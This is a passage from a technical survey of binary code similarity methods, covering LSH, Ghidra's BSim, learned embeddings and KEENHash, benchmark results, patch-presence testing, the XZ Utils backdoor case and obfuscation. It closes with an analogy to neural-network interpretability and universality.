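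Even short signatures take a while to compare if there are many millions of them. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of the comparisons by sorting items into buckets in such a way that similar items are likely to share one. The documentation for MCRIT, a toolkit for finding code that malware samples have in common, gives the example of a 256-number signature divided into 64 bands of four numbers. Each band determines one bucket. If two functions have Jaccard similarity s, all four numbers in a band agree with probability s⁴, so the probability that the functions share at least one bucket is

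1 − (1 − s⁴)⁶⁴.

This is over 99.9% for s = 0.6, 41% for s = 0.3 and 0.6% for s = 0.1. The tool looks in 64 buckets and compares the query only with the functions it finds there.

SimHash is another locality-sensitive hash. *Helping researchers find 0ld days* (2018), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, used it to find library functions inside statically linked programs. SimHash turns each feature into 128 random-looking bits and keeps 128 counters, one for each bit position. Each feature adds 1 to a counter if the corresponding bit is 1 and subtracts 1 if it is 0. The final hash has a 1 wherever the counter is positive. Functions with many features in common tend to get hashes that differ in few bits, which a processor can count very quickly.

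### How BSim builds and compares feature vectors

BSim, short for "Behavioral Similarity", has been part of Ghidra since December 2023. It takes its features from the decompiler's output, so they describe what a function computes more than which instructions it uses. Ghidra's documentation explains the method only briefly, but Quarkslab's *BSIM explained once and for all* reconstructs it from the source code.

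Ghidra first translates the function into P-code, a simple language that is the same for all processors. The decompiler then removes details that don't affect the result. For example, an arithmetic instruction on a PC sets six status flags, and the decompiler deletes the P-code for any flag that the program never reads.

Next, BSim gives each value in the function a hash based on its size and the operation that produces it. In each of three rounds, it mixes this hash with the hashes of the value's inputs. Suppose a function adds two inputs, multiplies the sum by a constant and loads the number stored at the resulting address. In simplified form, the hash of the loaded number would cover the following:

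```
start      load
round 1    load(multiply)
round 2    load(multiply(add, constant))
round 3    load(multiply(add(input, input), constant))
```

The final hash is one feature of the function. BSim also produces features from the control-flow graph, starting with the number of arrows that enter and leave each block, and others that combine the two kinds of information. The feature vector lists all these hashes and how often each occurs.

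According to Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim*, the features deliberately leave out constant values, register names and data types. Raising the limit in `store_name` from 31 to 63 would therefore not change its vector. Ghidra's *Basic BSim Queries* adds that the features include a call's arguments but not the name or contents of the called function. BSim would probably give `_strlwr` and `_strupr` the same vector, since they differ only in which function they call. Replacing `strcpy` with `strncpy` would change the vector because `strncpy` takes a third argument.

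Sharing a common feature, such as the addition of two ordinary integers, says little about whether two functions are related. BSim therefore borrows a weighting scheme from text search. In its standard form, a feature f that occurs in df(f) of N functions has the weight log(N/df(f)), so rare features count for more. BSim approximates this with a table of 1,000 common features, whose weights go down to about 0.67, and gives every feature outside the table a weight of 1. If a feature occurs n times in a function, BSim multiplies its weight by √(1 + log₂ n), so eight repetitions count only twice as much as one. The similarity of two functions is

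∑ min(w_A, w_B)² / (√∑w_A² · √∑w_B²),

where the upper sum covers the shared features and each lower sum covers all the features of one function. Suppose each function has one common feature of weight 0.7 and two rare ones of weight 1. If they share the common feature and one rare one, their similarity is 1.49/2.49 = 0.60. If they share both rare features instead, it is 2/2.49 = 0.80.

BSim reports a separate confidence score because a high similarity isn't always significant. Two functions that only return a constant have a similarity of 1.0, but the confidence is low because thousands of unrelated functions match them equally well. In an exercise in Ghidra's *Overview Queries*, many error-reporting functions in the database program PostgreSQL have identical vectors, so a search for any one of them returns them all.

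BSim indexes its vectors with locality-sensitive hashing to answer queries quickly. Ghidra's *Database Configuration* describes one setting for about 10 million functions and another, which takes more storage per function, for 100 million or more. The user has to choose between them before adding any data. Another setting lets BSim match 32-bit functions with 64-bit ones by ignoring the sizes of values.

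### Genius, Gemini and the first embeddings

The designers of BSim decided which properties of a function count. A learned method leaves this partly to training on examples. Its output is an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar functions get nearby lists. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/(5 · 5) = 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the similarity, because only the direction matters.

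Genius, which Feng, Zhou and colleagues published in 2016, represented each function as a control-flow graph with a few counts for each basic block, such as its numbers of instructions, calls and constants. It grouped a large sample of these graphs into clusters and described each new function by its similarity to a representative of every cluster. This required no neural network or training pairs, but comparing each function with all the representatives was slow.

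Gemini, which Xu, Liu and colleagues published a year later, used similar counts but computed the embedding with a neural network. Each block v has a list of counts x_v and a second list μ_v, which starts at zero. The network updates the second list several times:

μ_v ← tanh(W x_v + σ(∑ μ_u)).

The sum runs over the neighbouring blocks u, and training sets both the matrix W and the small network σ. After the first update, μ_v depends only on the block itself. Each later update adds information from blocks one step further away, so after the third, the list for block 4 of `store_name` includes information from block 1. The function's embedding is the sum of the lists for all blocks, multiplied by another learned matrix.

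To make training pairs, Xu and colleagues compiled the same source code for different processors and at different optimization levels. Pairs compiled from the same function had the target y = 1, and pairs from different functions had y = −1. Training reduced (cos − y)², where cos is the cosine similarity between the two functions' embeddings. For example, a matching pair with a cosine of 0.6 contributed (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the loss.

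### Instructions as text

Other researchers adapted methods for written language, treating instructions as words. Asm2Vec (Ding, Fung and Charland, 2019) follows paths through each function's control-flow graph to get sequences of instructions. It assigns a list of numbers to each function and trains a model to predict an instruction from that list and the neighbouring instructions. Functions that use instructions in similar ways get similar lists. Training requires a large collection of disassembled functions but no matching pairs.

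SAFE, which Massarelli, Di Luna and colleagues published in the same year, does not use the control-flow graph. It first computes an embedding for each instruction from the instructions that usually appear around it. A recurrent network then processes the sequence in both directions, and an attention step weights each position's contribution to the function's embedding. Like Gemini, SAFE is trained on pairs that are either the same function compiled in two ways or two different functions.

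### Transformers

In a transformer, the network behind modern language models, the numbers computed for each word or instruction can depend on every other part of the sequence. Developers usually pre-train it to predict hidden parts of the input, which requires no labels, and then fine-tune it on pairs of matching functions.

Pei, Xuan and colleagues (2020) trained Trex on information about what code does, as well as on the code itself. They ran short pieces of functions with arbitrary starting values and recorded the register contents. During pre-training, the network had to predict hidden instructions and values from the rest. It could thus learn that `add rbx, rbx` and `shl r12, 1` both double a number, which is hard to infer from the instructions alone. Fine-tuning and searches use only the code, so nobody has to run the programs in the collection.

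jTrans (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) takes the instructions of PC programs and represents a jump by its destination. The numbers that stand for a jump to position 40 are the same ones that mark position 40 in the sequence, which gives the transformer information about the control-flow graph. In pre-training, the network predicts hidden jump destinations as well as hidden instructions. Fine-tuning then uses a triplet loss. Each triplet consists of a function f, a differently compiled version p of the same function, and an unrelated function n:

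loss = max(0, m − cos(f, p) + cos(f, n)).

The margin m is how much closer the true match should be than the unrelated function. If m is 0.2 and the cosines are 0.7 for the match and 0.6 for the unrelated function, the loss is 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.1, and training moves the embeddings to reduce it. Once the cosines reach 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Shi and colleagues found that newer ones clearly outperform Gemini, Asm2Vec, SAFE and jTrans.

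### Language models and decompiled code

Recent systems make more use of models already trained on human language or source code. CLAP (2024) takes a function's instructions as input and is trained to give code and its plain-language explanation similar embeddings. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a source-code embedding model on about four million pairs of decompiled functions, half of them matching. Such a model can use any names and text that survive in the decompiled code.

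Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *KEENHash*, fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. They collected 40.5 million pairs, each consisting of a C or C++ function and Ghidra's decompiled version of it. The model turns both into embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Training processes 512 pairs at a time, and compares every source function s with its own decompiled version and with the other 511. This contrastive loss for source function i is

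−log( e^(t·cos(sᵢ, pᵢ)) / ∑ⱼ e^(t·cos(sᵢ, pⱼ)) ),

where the p are the decompiled functions and t is a scale that the training also sets. Take just two pairs and t = 5. If a source function has a cosine of 0.8 with its own decompiled version and 0.2 with the other, the fraction is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the cosine with the wrong one is 0.7, the fraction drops to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.47. Liu and colleagues also calculate the loss in the opposite direction, from decompiled function to source, and average the two.

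Training on source code lets Liu and colleagues add a public library to their collection without compiling it, whereas a model that accepts only binary code needs a build for every setting of interest.

Graph networks have also continued to develop, partly because of obfuscation, in which an author deliberately complicates a program to hinder analysis. An obfuscator can disrupt the control-flow graph by adding false blocks and jumps. *ORCAS* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore omits the jumps. It builds a graph from P-code operations and the values they use, and connects each block to the blocks it dominates, meaning those that execution can reach only by passing through it. In `store_name`, block 1 dominates the other three, but neither block 2 nor block 3 dominates block 4. A graph network then computes the embedding from this graph. In a test on about 1,800 functions, obfuscation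 changed the dominance relations less than it changed the control-flow graph, with a difference of 23.6% for the largest functions.

*Beyond Embeddings* (2025) criticizes embeddings in general as opaque, because an analyst can't tell from a cosine similarity of 0.93 what two functions have in common. It proposes having a language model describe each function by readable features, such as its inputs, outputs and probable purpose, which a database can then search.

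An embedding model processes each function separately, which makes search fast but prevents the model from comparing the details of two functions directly. Some systems therefore run a slower model on the query together with each top candidate, and use its results to reorder the list.

### Searching for whole programs with KEENHash

Malware analysts often want to find programs similar to a new sample. Matching its functions with those of every known program would take too long, so KEENHash reduces each program to a single embedding.

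To build KEENHash, Liu and colleagues embedded 56 million source functions from public projects and grouped them into 2²² (about 4.2 million) clusters. For a new program, KEENHash embeds each decompiled function and finds the nearest cluster, in effect treating two functions as matching if they belong to the same cluster. It then records which clusters occur in the program, using one bit per cluster. These bits would take 512 kilobytes, so KEENHash uses another hash to map them onto 65,536 positions, or 8 kilobytes. It considers two programs similar if their bits have a high Jaccard similarity.

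Liu and colleagues compared 31,230 query programs with a collection of 171,075, for a total of 5.3 billion comparisons. KEENHash took 396 seconds on 48 processor cores, or about 13 million comparisons per second. They estimated that BinDiffMatch, a diffing tool that uses embeddings and the call graph, would need 56 days. Neither time includes decompiling the programs or computing the function embeddings, which they did beforehand.

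KEENHash gains speed but loses accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested how well its clusters match individual functions and measured an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for BinDiffMatch. KEENHash ignores the call graph and can't distinguish functions in the same cluster. It is better suited to choosing which programs to examine than to replacing a diffing tool.

Shared library code causes trouble here too. By the Jaccard measure, optimized builds of the Unix commands `cp` and `ln` have about 72% of their functions in common, while optimized and unoptimized builds of `cp` have only 63%. A tool that counts all functions equally would conclude that `cp` is more similar to a different program than to another build of itself. KEENHash therefore offers a second embedding, a weighted average of the function embeddings. A function with L lines of decompiled code and S texts has the weight

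w = L^0.4/5 + S^0.45 + 1.

A 100-line function gets a weight of 2.3 if it has no texts and 5.1 if it has ten. The weighted average worked better on collections with a lot of shared code, while the cluster bits worked better on obfuscated programs.

In a malware detection test, KEENHash classified every sample correctly as malicious or harmless. The collection contained other samples from the same malware families, so the result is weak evidence of how KEENHash would handle a new family.

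### Combining several levels

An exact match is still the safest way to identify an unchanged library function, so tool developers have begun to offer exact and approximate methods together.

Hex-Rays announced the IDA Knowledge Engine as a server that compares code at four levels:

| Level | Methods that Hex-Rays names |
|---|---|
| Bytes | FLIRT and FLIRT 2.0 |
| Disassembled functions | Lumina |
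| Pseudocode | FLAKE and BBSH |
| Semantics | none |

Hex-Rays says customers can search their own programs and past analyses, as well as a supplied collection of signatures, hashes and embeddings from operating systems, ordinary software, malware and firmware. It also promises that the engine will explain why two functions match, which would address the complaint about opaque embeddings. The announcement gives no error rates and doesn't explain how the two pseudocode methods work or what happens when the levels disagree. Hex-Rays was looking for beta testers in early 2026 and in November did not list the engine among IDA's add-ons, so it may not be on general sale yet.

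The disassembler Binary Ninja (2026) introduced a more open design in version 6.0, though it is meant for comparing a few related programs rather than searching millions of functions. "Providers" propose matches, and "resolvers" choose among them. The built-in providers are BinDiff, which finds similar structure, and WARP, which finds exact matches. A plugin can add QBinDiff.

Shi and colleagues combined the ranked lists from two tools by a simple vote. Functions that both tools return come first, ordered by average rank. If one tool returns A, B, C, D and the other returns D, A, E, C, the average ranks are 1.5 for A, 2.5 for D and 3.5 for C. B and E follow because only one tool returned each, so the combined list is A, D, C, B, E.

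### Scoring a ranked list

If each query has exactly one correct answer, recall@k is the proportion of queries for which that answer is among the first k results. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes the exact position into account. For Q queries whose correct answers have the ranks r₁, …, r_Q, it is

MRR = (1/Q) · ∑ 1/rᵢ.

Suppose the correct answers to four queries rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 20th. Then recall@1 is 25%, recall@10 is 75%, and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05)/4 = 0.44. Moving an answer from 2nd to 1st raises MRR far more than moving one from 20th to 10th, which suits an analyst who reads from the top.

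Both measures depend on the size of the collection, because a larger collection has more wrong functions that could rank above the right one. Many studies use 10,000 functions, far fewer than a search through real firmware involves. A vulnerable function may also have many copies, and recall is then the proportion of them that the tool finds. Shi and colleagues found a median of 23 copies per query, so a list of ten results could contain at most 43% of the copies for a typical query.

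### From a query to a checked match

Suppose an analyst has a version of `store_name` without the length check and wants to know which devices contain it. The analyst first extracts the programs from the devices' firmware and computes an embedding for every function. This is the slow part, but the embeddings can serve for all later queries. The analyst then embeds `store_name` with the same model, and the search tool ranks the stored functions by cosine similarity. The top of the list might look like this:

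```
rank   similarity   device       function
1      0.97         router A     FUN_00412c80
2      0.95         camera B     FUN_0001a3f4
3      0.91         router C     FUN_00408e10
```

The scores don't show which of these are copies, so the analyst has to compare the decompiled code of each with the query. The function in router A might be the vulnerable version, and the one in camera B might be the same function with the length check. The one in router C might come from unrelated code that also finds the length of a string and copies it.

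This checking takes up much of an analyst's time. Three experts working with Shi and colleagues spent over 300 hours inspecting more than 10,000 functions to find the correct answers to 54 queries about known flaws. Of those functions, 1,442 were copies. The experts had to be unusually thorough because they were building a test set, and an analyst could stop much sooner.

Ghidra's documentation for BSim recommends setting low thresholds for similarity and confidence, then sorting the results and starting at the top. One of its exercises searches for `expandargv`, a function in a small program that comes with Ghidra, using an older version as the query. The side-by-side view shows that the newer version makes one call only under a certain condition and adds two calls to `free`, which releases memory. From these differences, the analyst can confirm that the newer version is an edited form of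 the same function.

Once satisfied with a match, the analyst can copy the function's name into the new program with one command. The analyst can also copy its data types, but Ghidra's *Evaluating Matches and Applying Information* warns that these may be wrong even when the similarity is 1.0, because a record's definition can change between versions without changing the features that BSim compares.

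## How well function matching works, and what a match does not prove

By 2022, researchers had published more than a hundred papers on function similarity, many reporting better results than any earlier method. Outsiders could rarely check these claims. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022), in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, cited a survey in which developers had released tools for only 12 of 61 methods. Researchers also used different test programs and measures, and usually compared a new method with only a couple of older ones, some of which were built for a different task.

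### Ten methods under the same conditions

Marcelli and colleagues retested ten representative methods, rebuilding most of them on a common framework so that differences in disassembly could not affect the results. They compiled seven open-source projects with eight compiler versions, at five optimization levels and for six processor types. Two functions counted as a match if they came from the same source code.

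They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random matching pair gets a higher score than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. They also measured recall@1, with 100 wrong functions for every correct one. The table shows results for the hardest task, in which the compiler, its settings and the processor could all differ.

| Method | AUC | Recall@1 |
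|---|---|---|
| MinHash of the function's bytes | 0.55 | 9% |
| SimHash of pieces of the control-flow graph | 0.70 | 20% |
| Asm2Vec | 0.65 | 7% |
| SAFE (longer input) | 0.83 | 9% |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 28% |
| Graph network from DeepMind and Google, 2019 | 0.87 | 44% |

Simple hashes did well when little had changed. The MinHash method had an AUC of 0.99 when only the compiler version differed and 0.92 when only the optimization level did. It failed when everything could change at once, where most of the learned methods did better. The learned methods had similar AUCs, despite claims of steady improvement, and the best method was already three years old. Elaborate features made little difference. When Marcelli and colleagues replaced Gemini's hand-designed features with a count of instruction types, its AUC stayed at 0.81.

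The one exception was CodeCMR, from the Chinese company Tencent. On part of the data, it ranked the right function first for 83% of queries, compared with 52% for the graph network. CodeCMR uses the decompiler's internal representation of a function, along with the numbers and text in the function. Tencent's researchers ran this test themselves because the system was too complex for Marcelli and colleagues to rebuild reliably.

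A search for known OpenSSL flaws in a Netgear router showed how an average can mislead. When the queries came from builds for ordinary PC processors, Gemini ranked the four vulnerable functions 432nd, 3rd, 1st and 155th. The study's version of the mean reciprocal rank counts any rank below tenth as zero, so the score was (0 + 1/3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.33. An analyst who read only the first ten results for each query would have missed two of the four flaws. A slower network that examines the query and a candidate function together ranked the four functions 1st, 1st, 1st and 2nd, but it has to process the query again with every function in the collection.

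### From the laboratory to firmware

Shi and colleagues tested nine tools, including newer ones, on 7.3 million functions compiled in 320 different ways. The best were their own model for decompiled code and HermesSim (2024), a graph network that represents a function by its operations and the values passed between them. In searches of 10,000 functions, with all compiler settings allowed to vary, the decompiled-code model ranked the right function first for 90.0% of queries, HermesSim for 88.5%, and Gemini for 15.4%. The field has therefore progressed since the first retest.

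These scores fell as the task became more realistic. With 100,000 functions to search, the two best tools ranked the right one first for 83.0% and 84.4% of queries. When the compiler could also inline functions, the figures dropped to 75.0% and 77.8%. Most of HermesSim's failures involved a function into which the two builds had inlined different code. That code averaged 73% of the function's size in these failures, compared with 24% across all such queries.

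Shi and colleagues then searched for copies of 54 vulnerable functions in their collection of 3.7 million firmware functions, whose compiler settings they didn't know. On average, 56% of HermesSim's first 25 results were copies, and those results included 68% of all the copies in the collection. Combining HermesSim with the decompiled-code model by a vote raised these figures to 64% and 76%. The scores aren't directly comparable with the laboratory ones, because a firmware query could have dozens of correct answers. Still, the share of top results that were correct was well below the 90% an analyst might have expected.

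The laboratory tests also left out many of the hardest cases, because both research groups excluded functions with fewer than five basic blocks. This removed about two-thirds of the functions that Marcelli and colleagues compiled. `store_name` has four blocks, so neither test would have included it.

### Different code for the same task

Almost all of these tests compare builds of the same source code. In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) added a harder comparison, between functions that different people had written for the same task. These came from programming contest solutions, so each pair had passed the same tests but might share little code. They also tested firmware, malware and obfuscated programs. They used Trex as its developers had trained it, and trained every other model separately on each dataset. The table gives the AUC for six of the nine models.

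| Model | Ordinary programs | Firmware | Obfuscated programs | Independently written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HermesSim | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Trex | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Zeek | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In the first two columns, only the optimization level differed. Most models did worse on firmware, but HermesSim's scores barely changed. HermesSim had near-perfect scores on recompiled code but did worse than SAFE, Gemini and Trex on independently written code. No model did well on independently written code, where the best recall@1 was 34%.

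One contest problem asked whether a train travelling between two stations stops at a third. In simplified form, two of the solutions looked like this:

```c
/* follow the train */
for (s = from; s != to; s += step)
    if (s == stop) found = 1;

/* compare positions */
found = (from < stop && stop < to) ||
        (to < stop && stop < from);
```

Only the first function has a loop, so the two functions' operations form very different graphs. HermesSim gave this pair a lower score than any other matching pair. HermesSim's graph removes differences the compiler introduces, such as the choice of registers, but preserves the method the programmer chose.

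Fan and colleagues attribute Trex's better result to its training on recorded executions. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE and Gemini had slightly higher AUCs without such training. HermesSim might also do better with more training data, since the contest dataset had only 2,322 functions for training, while the one for ordinary programs had 1.2 million.

Whether a low score here is a fault depends on the analyst's goal. A tool for recognizing a library should reject somebody else's code for the same task. But an analyst can't assume that a similarity search will find the same mistake in another programmer's independently written code. Shi and colleagues examined 500 high-ranking firmware functions that were not copies of the query, and only one contained a similar flaw.

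### A thousand wrong candidates

A false-match rate of 0.1% sounds low. In a collection of a million functions, however, it produces about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 wrong candidates for every query. Suppose that the collection also contains 23 true copies, the median in the firmware study, and that the tool finds 21 of them. The precision is then

21 / (21 + 1,000) = 2%,

so 98 out of 100 reported matches are wrong. For half of them to be right, the false-match rate would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 48,000.

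A high AUC can hide this problem. If a collection contains N wrong functions, the average number that rank above a true match is

(1 − AUC) · N.

With an AUC of 0.99 and a million functions, an average of about 10,000 wrong functions rank above the true match. A few very poor rankings may account for much of that average, so many true matches could still be near the top. An analyst therefore learns more from the rank of the true match than from the AUC.

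Sorting the results saves the analyst from reading all the wrong candidates, but it doesn't show where to stop. Shi and colleagues tried accepting everything above a fixed similarity score. For HermesSim, even the best threshold gave an F1 score of 40%, compared with 52% for taking the first 25 results. The best threshold also differed between tools. It is more effective to narrow the search first, for example by using text and version numbers to find the programs that contain the library. If that leaves 2,000 functions, the same false-match rate produces about two wrong candidates.

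### Bytes that the signature doesn't cover

Even a correct byte signature leaves part of a function unchecked. For `store_name`, FLIRT checks nothing after the first byte of the call to `strcpy`. The instructions after that call include these:

```
original     B8 FF FF FF FF     mov eax, -1
altered      B8 00 00 00 00     mov eax, 0
```

The original returns −1 when a name is too long. If someone changed these four bytes in the compiled program, the function would report success without copying anything. FLIRT would still label it `store_name`, because its pattern and checksum would be the same.

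For ordinary library recognition this risk is small, since people rarely edit a library function after compiling it. But a match only shows that the bytes it covers agree. An analyst who suspects tampering has to compare the whole function, including its constants, with a trusted build. Function ID's first hash ignores constants, so it would miss this change, but its second would normally detect it.

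### Telling a patched function from a vulnerable one

A similarity tool can rate a vulnerable function and its patched version as almost the same. Shi and colleagues inspected 500 confirmed copies of vulnerable functions in firmware and found that only 280, or 56%, contained the flaw. The others could have come from a version with the fix or from one older than the flaw.

Making a similarity model more tolerant of compiler changes doesn't solve this problem, because the model learns to ignore small differences between builds, and a patch is also a small difference. *PS3* (2023) therefore treats the question as a separate task, the patch-presence test. The test starts from a known patch and checks whether the target is closer to the vulnerable or the patched version.

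Researchers have tried several ways to tell whether a binary has been patched. According to *Fine-Grained 1-Day Vulnerability Detection in Binaries via Patch Code Localization* (2025), the tool Fiber links the changed source lines to instructions and looks for those instructions in the target. BinXray finds the blocks that the patch changed and compares the paths through them. PS3, like BinHunt, uses symbolic execution, and it compares the code's effects.

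Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing*, avoid having to compile the two reference versions. Their system, SyLares, compares the patch's source code with the target's decompiled code. One of their examples is a 2013 fix in OpenSSL that changed how a function checks the protocol version. In simplified form:

```
vulnerable source      version >= 0x0303
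patched source         version == 0x0303
decompiled target      version ^ 771
```

0x0303 is 771 in decimal, and `^` (exclusive or) gives zero only if the two numbers are equal. The target therefore tests for equality, so it contains the fix. A language model finds the relevant lines and translates both versions into formulas with the same variable names. A theorem prover then decides which formula the target matches. In the group's earlier system, Lares, the theorem prover could handle only 20% of cases, and the language model decided the rest. In this example, the language model misread the exclusive or and gave the wrong answer.

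The table shows F1 scores for programs built for 32-bit PC processors at four optimization levels, from none (O0) to the highest (O3).

| Tool | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinXray | 0.66 | failed | failed | failed |
| PS3 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Lares | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SyLares | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Half of the test functions contained the patch, so a program that labeled every function "patched" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100%, and an F1 of 0.67. PS3's F1 on optimized code was no higher. SyLares did clearly better, but 18% of the functions it labeled patched were still vulnerable. The theorem prover now handles every case, but it can only check the formulas it receives, and the language model may translate the code incorrectly.

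SyLares also relies on another tool to find the right function first. In optimized programs, that function may no longer exist separately. *Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a fix in the network tool tcpdump that raised two length checks from 8 bytes to 12. In an optimized build, the compiler had inlined the affected function into a much larger one. The paper's system, PatchAlign, searches overlapping pieces of every function, so it can find the affected code inside its caller. A language model then compares that code with both reference versions and labels it "vulnerable", "patched" or "uncertain". The "uncertain" label is useful because a wrong "patched" could leave a device open to attack.

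### When the trusted library is the problem

Recognizing a library doesn't show that it is safe. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had gained the project's trust over about two years, become a maintainer and put the backdoor into the project's own releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads XZ's library, liblzma, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines.

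The hidden code was stored in compiled form inside files that looked like test data. When certain Linux distributions built their packages, a script in the official release archive extracted the code and linked it into the library. The script also changed the code that selects a checksum routine for the processor, so that it called `_get_cpuid`. That name differs by one underscore from `__get_cpuid`, the compiler's standard helper for identifying the processor.

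A catalogue built from one of the affected packages would have listed the hidden code as part of liblzma. A match with that catalogue would have been correct, since the code did come from the official release, but it might have led an analyst to skip the backdoor. Comparing the library with its previous version would have revealed the new functions, but alongside all the legitimate changes in a major release. Comparing it with a library built from the project's public source repository would have made the extra code stand out, because the repository did not contain the script that activated the backdoor.

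### Obfuscation and deliberate imitation

An author can also obfuscate a function so that tools miss it. Fan and colleagues found that most models did worse on obfuscated programs, with AUCs as low as 0.64, but HermesSim still had a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues tested ORCAS, which relies on the dominance relations between blocks, and seven other tools on programs that combined three kinds of obfuscation: complicated substitutes for simple instructions, false branches and rearranged control flow. They measured the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is high when a tool finds most of the matches with few false ones. With 100 non-matching pairs for every matching one, random guessing would score about 0.01. ORCAS scored 0.865, HermesSim 0.764, and none of the other six exceeded 0.15. Results depend on the programs, the obfuscation and the measure, so HermesSim's perfect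 result in the other study doesn't mean that obfuscation is a solved problem.

The dominance relations explain only part of ORCAS's lead over HermesSim. Removing them lowered its score on the combined obfuscations by about 4%, less than half of that lead. ORCAS also did well in a search for eight known flaws in obfuscated programs. For one of them, it found all ten versions of the vulnerable function among 18,719 functions. However, Wang and colleagues turned off function inlining in this test, which made the search easier than it would be in many real programs.

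An obfuscator makes code harder to understand without necessarily targeting a particular similarity model. An attacker who can query the model can instead try changes to the code and keep those that move the score in the desired direction. Capozzi (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, found that such attacks could make matching functions look different and unrelated functions look alike. The second result matters most to an analyst who skips recognized code. A high similarity score is therefore weaker evidence in malware, whose author has a reason to manipulate it, than in ordinary software.

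### Evidence on analysts' time

Few published results show how much time these tools save people. The retests by Marcelli, Shi and Fan test tools against known answers. None of them compares analysts who have a matching tool with analysts who work on the same programs without it, so they don't show whether the tool saves time or changes what people find. Reports from practice are encouraging but also lack this comparison. For example, Dullien and Rolles needed under three hours for the ISA Server patch, but nobody timed the same work without their tool.

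How much work signatures save an analyst depends on how many library functions the analyst would otherwise have opened by mistake, and on how much a name such as `strlen` helps in understanding the functions that call it. The number of recognized functions doesn't measure this. Signatures named 1,169 functions in the qBit malware, but an analyst would never have read all of them, because experienced analysts start with a suspicious string or system call and follow the code from there.

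The effort needed to check matches is somewhat easier to estimate. Experts took about two minutes per function to label the firmware results for Shi and colleagues. At that rate, rejecting a thousand wrong candidates from a single query would take more than 30 hours, though an analyst could stop sooner. Language models may take over some of this checking. Shi and colleagues report that the models did it well in preliminary experiments, and SyLares costs about $0.30 per case, so testing a thousand candidates for a patch would cost about $300.

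## The search for the same circuits in different neural networks, since 2020

FLIRT is useful because thousands of programs contain the same `strlen`, and one signature can recognize it in all of them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggested that neural networks might also have parts in common. After studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, they made three claims that they called speculative: a network contains understandable features, its weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The third claim is called universality.

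If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model, but if it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues had so far found neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1 and three other image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two neurons can respond to the same pictures for different reasons, as when one detects fur and the other detects a dog's body. Better evidence would be that features match in several layers and that similar weights connect them in each network.

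### A network as a compiled program

In June 2022, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the study of neural networks with reverse engineering:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary file | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations) |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
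| Variable | Neuron or feature |

An instruction that adds 5 to a memory location means little until the analyst knows what that location holds. Olah argued that researchers must similarly divide a network's activations into understandable features before its weights make sense. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, made the same comparison in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Olah did not extend the comparison to library recognition, so the periodic table of 2020 remains the closest counterpart to a signature file.

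Two builds of `strlen` resemble each other because they come from the same source code. Trained networks, however, have no source code, as Olah also noted in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two networks are therefore more like two programmers' independent solutions to the same problem, which even the best function-similarity tools match poorly.

A catalogue of circuits would depend on three claims: that the same features recur in different networks, that networks use the same algorithm for the same task, and that a researcher can apply an explanation worked out for one network to the next without checking it again. The third is the strongest, and analysts rely on its equivalent whenever they skip a function because FLIRT has named it `strlen`.

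### Why a circuit has no signature

A compiled function has an entry point that other code calls, but a circuit in a neural network has no such boundary, because nearly every neuron in one layer connects to nearly every neuron in the next. Researchers therefore decide which connections are important enough to count as part of a circuit.

The order of the neurons within a layer is also arbitrary. These two small networks give the same output for every input:

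```
network A                       network B
h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)            h1 = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2)            h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
y  = 5·h1 + h2                  y  = h1 + 5·h2
```

A layer of just ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orders.

Features that are directions in the activations allow even more freedom. Suppose one part of a network writes the list of numbers Wx and a later part reads it by multiplying it by a matrix R. For any rotation matrix Q,

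(RQᵀ)(QW)x = RWx,

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. A network with the weights QW and RQᵀ would behave exactly like the original, although every feature would point in a new direction. FLIRT can put wildcards over the bytes that change because a relocation table marks them. In a network, any weight may change.

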